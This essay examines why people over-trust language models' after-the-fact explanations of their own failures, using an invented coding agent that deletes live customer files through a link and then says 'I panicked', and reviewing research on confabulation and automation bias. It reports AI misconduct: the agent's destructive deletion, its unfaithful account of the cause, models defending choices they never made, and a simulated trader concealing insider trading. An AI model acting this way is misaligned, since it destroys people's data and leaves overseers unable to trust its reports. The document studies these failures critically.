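# Why people over-trust language models' explanations of themselves, and how that misleads investigations of AI failures

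## What it means for a model to explain itself after a failure

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time by predicting what should come next. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. When an agent does damage, the people affected often ask it why, and it answers in fluent first-person prose. This answer is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a behaviour that the model produces afterwards, usually because someone asked. Investigators conducting an incident review, which is an inquiry into what happened in a failure, what caused it and what would prevent it, then have to decide how much weight to give the explanation as evidence. The process that produces the explanation is not much like remembering, even though the result reads like a witness's testimony.

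An invented case will help. A developer asks a coding agent to fix some failing tests and tidy the test folder. The folder contains an entry called accounts_copy, which looks like a subfolder but is a link to the company's live customer records. The agent runs a command that deletes accounts_copy and everything beneath it, the command follows the link, and four thousand live files disappear. The developer asks, "Why did you delete the live files?" The agent replies, "I panicked and deleted the files." (The mechanism is realistic: TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a developer's Reddit post about losing some 48,000 live files to a cleanup that followed links out of a test environment.)

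### Four records of one event

The software around the model keeps an action log, a record of the commands the agent issued and the results it received. Here the log contains the deletion command, the time and a message that the command succeeded. It doesn't include the agent's reason for issuing the command, and it may not show that accounts_copy was a link, because a plain directory listing does not mark links.

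The reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before and between its actions. Suppose that a few seconds before the deletion the agent wrote "accounts_copy looks like a leftover duplicate, remove it". Because this line came before the deletion, it could have influenced it, while the agent's later talk of panic could not. Finding out whether it did would take experiments. The developer may never get to read the line, because many products show only a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace. In Anthropic's API for its Claude models, the field for the model's thinking comes back empty unless the request asks for a summary, according to the company's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*.

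The sentence about panic is the post-hoc explanation. The remaining account is that of the operator, the person or organisation running the agent, here the developer. Only the developer can report who created the link, why the agent had permission to delete live records, and what "tidy" was supposed to cover. The developer also has a stake in the outcome, since saying that the agent panicked draws attention away from the permissions.

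### What the model works from

When someone asks a model to explain a failure, the surrounding software adds the question to the conversation so far and passes the whole text to the model. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, which means the developer's program sends the full history again with every request. The earlier messages in the assistant's role do not have to come from Claude, and developers can write them themselves. A model may therefore be asked to explain a step that another model took or a programmer typed in, and the step will look the same as one of its own.

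The model uses the text so far to compute scores for the possible next fragments, or tokens. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates a consequence of this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks which number it chose, and it answers 7. Suppose the experimenter allows randomness only in that final reply. Every run is then identical until the final reply begins, yet one run may end in 7 and another in 3, so no run can have held a number of its own beforehand. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later reason for it, as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed. The later question adds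 tokens to the text, so the model answers from a state that did not exist when it acted.

This argument is based on how the models are built and comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher. It rules out reading "I panicked" as proof of what was happening at the moment of deletion, because the model generated that sentence from a transcript that already contained failing tests, a deletion and an unhappy developer. Shkolnikov accepts that models might still hold a hidden choice or reason, and points to measurements inside the model as the kind of evidence that could establish this.

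Developers train language models on trillions of tokens of human writing, then train them further to produce replies that people rate highly. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that both stages push explanations towards what sounds right to a person, and that the second may even make them less accurate about the model. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure either effect. The hypothesis fits the example, since people who wipe a disk by accident tend to write about panic and remorse, which probably made the model more likely to write about panic too.

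The wording of the question matters too. "Why did you delete the live files?" presupposes that the agent did it and that it had a reason. The AI Weirdness blog post *chatgpt will apologize for anything* gives an absurd example, a complaint to ChatGPT about advice it never gave, to hire a giraffe as a startup's chief executive.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether models would defend a choice they had not made. Fifteen models from eight providers each chose the better of two replies and gave reasons. Wu then told them, in a friendly tone, that they had preferred the other reply, and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33 per cent. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 reversed itself and praised the reply it had just called unhelpful. Wu also ran a version in which the first answer was only a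 label, so the transcript no longer contained the model's reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four models (in DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent), although six still detected nearly every swap. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and choosing between two replies is very different from deleting a folder. Still, Wu attributes even successful resistance to text matching or re-reading the conversation, so an investigator who asks the question in a fresh session, without the original transcript, removes the main thing that could keep the answer accurate. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models' descriptions of internal states, such as "I'm uncertain", which framing alone can change while the model's functional state stays the same.

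Much of what an investigator would want to know is not in the transcript. The operating system resolved the link, the deletion tool had a default setting for links, somebody set the permissions months earlier, and a server log may show another program touching the same files. The model has none of this information unless a tool returns it or a person pastes it in. It also has no record of its own training, so it cannot look up the examples that made it treat a folder like this one as disposable. An agent that can open the server logs may give a far better account, but the improvement comes from the logs. Without them, the model will usually still answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) recounts how New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real, and it assured them that they could find the cases in Westlaw and LexisNexis.

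### Plausible and faithful explanations

Research on explanations distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which readers easily confuse. Agarwal and colleagues define an explanation as plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. In practice, a plausible explanation convinces a reader, while a faithful one identifies the factors that produced the behaviour. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model did the right thing, since a model can accurately describe how it reached a bad decision.

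Suppose the developer rebuilds the system on a spare machine and runs a counterfactual test, which means changing one suspected cause at a time and running the agent many times to see whether its behaviour changes. The agent still deletes the folder after the developer removes the failing tests that supposedly made it panic. It leaves the folder alone when the developer renames the link accounts-copy, with a hyphen in place of the underscore. "I panicked" is therefore plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation is "I deleted it because its name had an underscore", which most readers wouldn't take seriously. The line in the reasoning trace now looks doubtful too, because a folder called accounts-copy looks just as much like a leftover duplicate.

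Agarwal and colleagues give a medical example, also invented. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the physician. In fact the prediction depends on the weekday of the appointment or the number of days since the last visit. In their opposite example, a student asks a model for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, in which case that would be the faithful explanation, but the student learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. They conclude that which property matters depends on how the explanation will be used. An incident review clearly needs a faithful explanation, as the physician does, because a plausible account of some other process will not prevent the next deletion.

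Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but they can't judge whether it is faithful that way. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Counterfactual tests are one such proxy, and they are harder to interpret than the example suggests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with them. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Removing a comma can change a result. A model may also ignore the altered part of the input and answer from what it learned in training. An investigator would need many runs, and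 other spelling changes for comparison, before treating the developer's underscore as a cause.

### Event, cause and motive in one sentence

"I panicked and deleted the files" makes three claims. The first is about an event: the files are gone, and this agent's command removed them. The second is about the cause. It attributes the deletion to a reaction to the failing tests and doesn't mention the link, the permissions or the folder's name. The third is about motive, or the state of mind behind the act. It presents the deletion as a lapse under pressure by an agent that otherwise meant well.

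Claims about what happened, what caused it and what motivated it need different evidence. The action log and the file system can show what happened, and counterfactual tests bear on the cause. Motive is much harder to establish, as Shkolnikov shows with a coin-tossing example. One coin decides whether a system announces that it will trade on insider information, and a second decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the result is a plan to trade and conceal, although nothing in the system chose concealment because of its effect on anyone. Before inferring a deceptive mechanism from such behaviour, Shkolnikov wants evidence that the model favours a falsehood more when it brings an advantage. In a trading simulation, this means comparing how readily the model denies a trade it made, which protects its gains, with how readily it confesses to a trade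 it never made, which has no such benefit. Even if the model passes that test, the strategy may still have come from its training data or from the role the prompt assigned it.

The same caution applies to a confession. If the agent had claimed that the folder was empty, the developer might have suspected a cover-up, though a stale directory listing would explain the claim equally well. The agent's actual answer sounds contrite, but that is no better evidence of contrition than the false claim would have been of a cover-up. The developer may also believe the whole answer because part of it is true. Finding the files gone confirms what happened, but not the rest of the answer.

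Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Both terms come from settings in which a machine recommends and a person decides, as with the physician and the epilepsy score. They also apply to explanations of failures, because people use those explanations to decide what to repair. A developer who accepts the panic story might instruct the agent to stay calm and ask before deleting anything, but leave the link and the permissions unchanged.

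### Whether such answers are explanations at all

Sarkar considers the word "explanation" part of the problem. An explanation in the strict sense, which he calls "mechanismal", draws on facts about the mechanism: the model's structure, its training data, its weights, or the activations involved in a particular output. Techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a result, give explanations of this kind. When a model is asked to explain an output, it runs again and predicts more tokens to satisfy the request. It does not examine the process that generated the original output. If the facts about that process are not accessible to the model, Sarkar argues, its explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no grounding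 in the mechanism. He proposes calling such statements "exoplanations", because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain. They may happen to be correct, but they deserve no more authority than any other output of the model.

The weak point is the condition about access. Most current language models compute each new token partly from intermediate values computed for earlier tokens, so some of the earlier processing is in principle available when the model composes E. Whether models use it when they describe themselves is an empirical question that Sarkar's short workshop paper does not settle. There is also evidence that the explanations carry information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they had its explanations, which for the best performers corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Yet in a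 driving dilemma, one model acted against its own stated reason when the experimenters swapped the pedestrians' genders, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. Better prediction does not refute Sarkar either, because what a model writes can reveal its tendencies even if it cannot access its own workings.

Sarkar does not want to ban exoplanations. He observes that people rarely explain themselves by reference to their neurons, yet still manage to justify and compare their choices usefully. He proposes that when a user asks a model to explain its output, the model should first state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against the output, which the user can weigh.

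Herrewijnen and colleagues extend that idea in their position paper of July 2026. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially "actionable", meaning that they can help people make informed decisions and take effective action. Their doubts about faithfulness start from Sarkar's point about access, and they add that asking for an explanation may alter the decision itself and that models tend to agree with the people they talk to. The uses they propose include putting the results of more faithful but technical methods into plain language, and supplying arguments that a human decision-maker can weigh. For systems that act on their own, they suggest that self-explanations can help with auditing and debugging after the fact, but consider them insufficient in high-stakes settings without stronger monitoring.

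The paper is an opinion piece with no experiments, and its position is not entirely consistent. It recommends treating self-explanations as arguments instead of faithful accounts, but it also says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation and that usefulness complements faithfulness without replacing it. For an investigation, the two statements are compatible only if "acting on" an explanation means checking it. If the agent had suggested that accounts_copy might be a link, the developer could have checked with one command, and the suggestion would have been useful whether or not the model had any insight into its own processing.

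## Experiments on why people accept reasons and trust machines

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied whether people check what they are told, using strangers who gave reasons and simple alarm systems that gave advice. The experiments on reasons are weaker than their reputation, though writers often cite them as evidence that a well-formed reason persuades people whatever it contains. The experiments on trust in machines have held up better.

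### A reason with nothing in it

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the best-known experiment. An experimenter approached 120 people at a library copying machine at the City University of New York, just before they put their money in, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a reason, either "because I'm in a rush" or "because I have to make copies". Langer and colleagues called the second reason "placebic", after the placebo pill, because it adds no information, since everyone who uses a copier has to make copies. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

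| Share of people who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues argued that people follow a learned script in which a favour plus a reason calls for agreement, so they respond to the form of the sentence without taking in its meaning. For a large favour, the empty reason did not increase agreement, and even the real reason's advantage was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

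The seriousness of an incident may not stop investigators from accepting a poor explanation. Langer and colleagues varied how much effort it took to agree to a request, not how serious the matter was. Accepting an explanation during an investigation takes almost no effort at the time compared with checking it.

The results are also statistically uncertain. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed them in a blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). With small and large favours combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 50 per cent with an empty one and 62.5 per cent with a real one. The gap between no reason and an empty reason is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be chance. For small favours alone, the gap is 33 points, with a standard error of 14. The theory also depends on the effect differing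 between small and large favours, and the standard error of that difference is 19 points.

A second experiment in the original paper shows how easily the theory can be adjusted to fit unexpected results. Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. Doctors returned it more often when the covering letter took a form the researchers considered typical (55 against 32 per cent). The researchers had expected the form to make no difference to the other group, but that group returned the questionnaire less often when the letter was typical (20 against 37 per cent). They then suggested that different kinds of people expect different kinds of letter.

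In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes ran new studies at copying machines. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed to the request when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the content. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, but Folkes had changed some of the wording and conditions, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the popular version, in which any reason starting with "because" is enough. The popular version appears in business books and in an economics article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

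Attempts to repeat the experiment with software have given mixed results. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and found that empty explanations may produce levels of trust similar to real ones. With 30 people in three groups, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with three classifiers, one very accurate, one mediocre and one almost always wrong. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of the three. They lowered trust in the very accurate classifier, but lowered trust in the mediocre one only when the explanations were poor.

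*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that its 213 participants trusted an optimisation system more when it came with a genuine explanation. Whether the explanation was a picture, rules or ordinary language made no significant difference. Participants' ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not rise as consistently. People can evidently trust a system more without feeling that they understand it better, although this experiment can't show what an empty explanation would have done.

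### Easy reading and the feeling of understanding

"I panicked and deleted the files" names a cause that could be true or false, so it is not an empty reason. It may appeal to people partly because it is easy to follow. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

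The experiment varied legibility by changing the colour of the print, which has no bearing on where Osorno is. Applying the result to a model's prose means assuming that smooth grammar and a familiar story have the same effect as dark ink. Most readers also have little else to go on when they judge a statement about an obscure town, whereas an investigator usually has logs. Reading those logs should reduce the influence of fluency.

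Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The same people then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it far stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories.

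Their participants overrated their own knowledge, so the result does not directly concern being persuaded by somebody else. The procedure could still help in a review. A developer who feels satisfied with "I panicked" could try to write down each step between the failing tests and the command that followed the link into the live records. "I panicked" doesn't describe any of those steps, which is easy to miss until someone tries to list them.

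### People explaining their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected cases in which people did not know why they had done something, though anyone who asks "why did you do that?" assumes that they do. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly all denied that position had mattered.

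Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from shared ideas about what normally causes it, without observing the actual cause. This is why outsiders who only hear the situation described tend to give the same reasons. On this view, an explanation will be right whenever the real cause is also the obvious one, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the speaker had special access to the cause.

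The stocking study supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. A shopper who praised the fabric may have accurately reported a real impression without knowing that the order of inspection had produced it. Nisbett and Wilson also studied influences that people tend not to notice, so their evidence gives no reason to doubt someone who says she opened a file because a colleague asked her to.

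Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. The 120 participants picked the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed one, many gave reasons without hesitation, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness, and the reasons are confabulations, which are sincere-sounding accounts made up without access to the real cause. Wu's swapped-preference test used a version of this procedure on language models, some of which defended a choice they had not made.

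The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for real choices with the reasons they gave for swapped ones, and found no clear difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. The stakes were low and the choice was soon forgotten, so people would presumably notice if someone swapped their house or their job. Still, the result suggests that an explanation's confidence and detail are poor evidence that it describes a real choice.

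Asking people why they did something works well enough when they had a plan and remember it. When they had no plan, or never noticed what influenced them, they usually still answer, and the answer sounds much the same. People who ask a language model the same question bring a habit formed in conversations where the speaker often did know. All this means that listeners were already poor at spotting made-up reasons before machines were involved, though it does not prove that models confabulate the way people do.

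### Missing what the machine misses, obeying what it gets wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail an experiment with a matching design and matching error rates.

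Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever an event required it. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the map and gauges were always accurate but the aid could be wrong.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these rates as about 41 and 3 per cent. The aid also issued six wrong instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these. Only one student obeyed none, and 23 per cent obeyed all six.

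These students thought the aid was fallible. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94. Students who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. Relying on the aid was therefore sensible, but it led to errors when the aid failed, and incident reviews examine those cases.

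Skitka also tested whether people who follow a wrong instruction have considered and dismissed the other evidence or never looked at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told them how reliable each source was, varied the figures over 18 decisions, and scored each choice as +1 for the computer or −1 for the gauges. The average was 0.01, and the students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 students, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the other instruments. If the same holds for incident reviews, placing the action log next to the model's answer may help more than a general warning about models. However, this extrapolates from students who made imaginary decisions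 using reliability figures that no investigator has.

Simple remedies did little in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Working with a partner, being told to verify the aid's instructions, and seeing the word "Verify" with each instruction did not reduce either kind of error. Teaching students about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

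Trained pilots made the same mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

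Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of highly computerised aircraft, when describing how they had reached their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. This finding connects automation bias with confabulation. An investigator who relied on those descriptions would overestimate how much evidence the pilots had. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

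### What explanations do to reliance on AI advice

Most of this early work involved alerts and instructions given without reasons. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 more recent experiments, nearly a third of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. The most common measure was how often people agreed with incorrect AI advice.

Incorrect automated advice can greatly reduce doctors' accuracy. Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 30 physicians to interpret heart traces. An incorrect automated diagnosis reduced accuracy from about 85 to 42 per cent among cardiology fellows and from 86 to 27 per cent among the other physicians. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning,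 the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The experimenters deliberately built up trust and chose the error rate, so these figures shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary clinical work.

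Adding an explanation to an AI's advice often does not help. Romeo and Conti found that explanations tended to make AI systems more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate, and in several experiments they increased trust in wrong advice. Complex explanations overloaded people. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants and found that very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. But in a maze-solving study with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did reduce over-reliance under specific conditions. They argue that people will use an explanation when it is easy to follow and the task is hard enough to make it worth the effort.

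Making people think for themselves helped more reliably. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried measures such as having participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but participants trusted and preferred the systems with simple explanations. Asking investigators which kind of account they find most helpful may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

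People do catch some of a machine's errors, however. In an experiment described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed a navigation aid 75.3 per cent of the time when it was right and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong. Showing them more about how the aid worked made no significant difference when it was wrong. The causes of automation bias are unsettled. Romeo and Conti regard high workload and difficult tasks as major contributors, but in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* neither interruptions nor more complex cases significantly changed the rate of either type of error when the computer's advice was wrong.

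Three of the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed found no automation bias, including one in which 124 police officers assessed descriptions of crimes. Participants accepted advice that matched what they already thought and doubted advice that did not, which is confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti reply that this explanation leaves out people who express reluctance about AI advice and then follow it even when it is wrong. If confirmation bias is the main problem, a developer in the deletion example who already suspects that the agent lost control will accept "I panicked" and might well reject "its name had an underscore", although both explanations come from the same agent. The review may also overstate how common automation bias is, because it included only studies that set out to examine automation bias or over-reliance, and it left out preprints and conference papers.

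### From copiers and cockpits to language models

None of the classic experiments involved a machine that explained its own past behaviour in fluent prose. Such prose probably makes automation bias worse, because assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it identified did not test directly. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that persuasive self-explanations may lead to unwarranted trust and so to automation bias, citing Romeo and Conti for the link between unwarranted trust and automation bias. The review mostly covers people deciding whether to follow a recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a choice of job candidate. Accepting an explanation of a past failure is a different kind of decision, and people may be more suspicious of a system that has just deleted their files than of one that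 has repeatedly been right.

Skitka and Johansson could also count their participants' errors, because Skitka knew which gauge readings were correct and Johansson knew which photograph the participant had picked. After a real failure, the cause may be unknown, and a reviewer who accepts the model's account may never find out that it was wrong. To measure how often people accept wrong accounts, researchers have to give them explanations written by a language model for cases where the right answer is known, and record which ones they believe.

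## Experiments on people who read language-model explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE-Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. Exam questions suit this kind of experiment because they have an answer key. The researchers showed the problems and an AI's answers to high school graduates recruited online, who should know enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to ignore it and solve the problem themselves.

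Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 3 dollars plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the full reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1, the model that had answered the question, and a third saw a summary of that trace written by GPT-4o-mini. The remaining two groups read post-hoc explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3. For the one-sided version, V3 received the problem and R1's answer and had to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the two-sided version, V3 gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

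| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 47.3% | not asked |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 74.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 51.0% | 66.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 46.9% | 67.7% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

### How to calculate false trust

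Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers a person judges correct that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

False trust is the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half the answers in the experiment were wrong, it equals W ÷ (W + R), where W is the percentage of wrong answers people accepted and R is the percentage of right answers they accepted. Without an explanation, false trust was 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3 per cent. With a one-sided explanation, it was 58.0 ÷ (58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9 per cent.

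People who read the one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Their rate of false trust was still lower, because they also accepted many more right answers, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those they accepted. Over four wrong and four right answers, they accepted an average of 0.15 more wrong answers and 0.54 more right ones.

The better measure depends on what the reader will do with the answer. If every accepted wrong answer causes damage, W matters most. False trust is more useful to someone who has already accepted an answer and wonders how safe it is. Palod and colleagues note that someone who rejected every answer would get the best false-trust score, so it can't show on its own how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. R minus W is a simple measure of that ability, and it was 6.2 points for the answer alone and 16.0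 for the one-sided explanation.

False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted answers at the same rates as the answer-only group did, false trust would be about 9 per cent when one answer in ten was wrong and about 89 per cent when nine in ten were. Nobody knows what proportion of models' accounts of their own failures are wrong, so the percentages in the table can't be used to estimate false trust in incident reviews.

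### Whether the figures support the headline

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept AI answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell the difference. In the introduction, they go further and claim that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. This contradicts their own figures, in which false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute that result to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation, so the explanations would have helped.

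The claim about reasoning traces is also weak. People who read the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer (54.0 against 54.2 per cent), and accepted right answers much more often. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21.0 points for the trace and 20.8 for the two-sided explanation, and the two groups were equally accurate overall. Both the two-sided explanation and the reasoning summary led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

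Many of these differences could be chance. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is nearly 20 points wide. For wrong answers, the interval runs from 44.2 to 63.8 per cent without an explanation and from 48.2 to 67.2 per cent with a one-sided explanation. If the judgments were independent, the 3.8-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the 13.6-point rise for right answers would be about twice its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made several judgments. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that explanations led people to accept right answers than that they led people to accept wrong ones.

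The significance tests in an appendix allow for differences between people and between questions, but they only compare other conditions with the two-sided explanation. They don't compare no explanation with either the one-sided explanation or the trace, which is the comparison the headline finding depends on. People had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer after a one-sided explanation as after a two-sided one (p = .017). They were also less likely to judge correctly with no explanation than with a two-sided one (p = .032). These are two of fifteen tests, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. In a simpler calculation in the same appendix, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided explanation than with no explanation, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

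### The explanation that seemed most informative

After each problem, the four groups who had read an explanation answered yes or no to the question "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" Participants answered yes 83.0 per cent of the time after reading the one-sided post-hoc explanation and 56.5 per cent of the time after reading the real reasoning trace. Yet DeepSeek V3 had written the post-hoc explanation without access to R1's trace. It had been given the question and the answer and told to justify the answer.

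The evidence for this result is stronger than for the acceptance rates. Compared with the two-sided explanation, the odds of a yes were 2.8 times as high for the one-sided explanation and 0.41 times as high for the trace, both with p below .001. This result also bears most directly on investigations, because the question was about how the model had reached its answer, and people gave the highest ratings to a text written without access to that process.

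The paper's sample texts suggest why. The problem is an integral, and R1 got it right. In its trace, R1 states a shortcut, questions whether it is always valid, derives it again, works through the calculation, reconsiders the conditions and considers how to format the answer. V3's explanation uses the same shortcut and method of integration but sets out the steps in order without the detours, like a worked solution in a textbook. The two texts agree on the method here because it is a standard way to solve the problem. Similarly, outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's research could guess people's reasons without any access to their minds.

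Participants may also have understood the question differently from how the researchers meant it. Someone who could finally follow the integral might well have answered yes without having any view about R1. The trace is also an imperfect standard, since a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. Still, the participants' impression did not depend on whether the text came from the model that had answered. An operator who hears "I panicked" and feels that the deletion now makes sense has the same kind of impression.

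People's replies to the same yes-or-no question were also related to whether they accepted the model's answer. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8 per cent of the time. When they did not, they accepted it 35.6 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 66.7 per cent of the time. Palod and colleagues suggest that a helpful-seeming trace persuades people that the answer must be right. People who already believe an answer could also be more inclined to find its reasoning helpful. With the two-sided explanation, by contrast, people judged more accurately when they found it helpful (64.0 per cent) than when they did not (50.9 per cent).

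### Larger experiments on right and wrong answers

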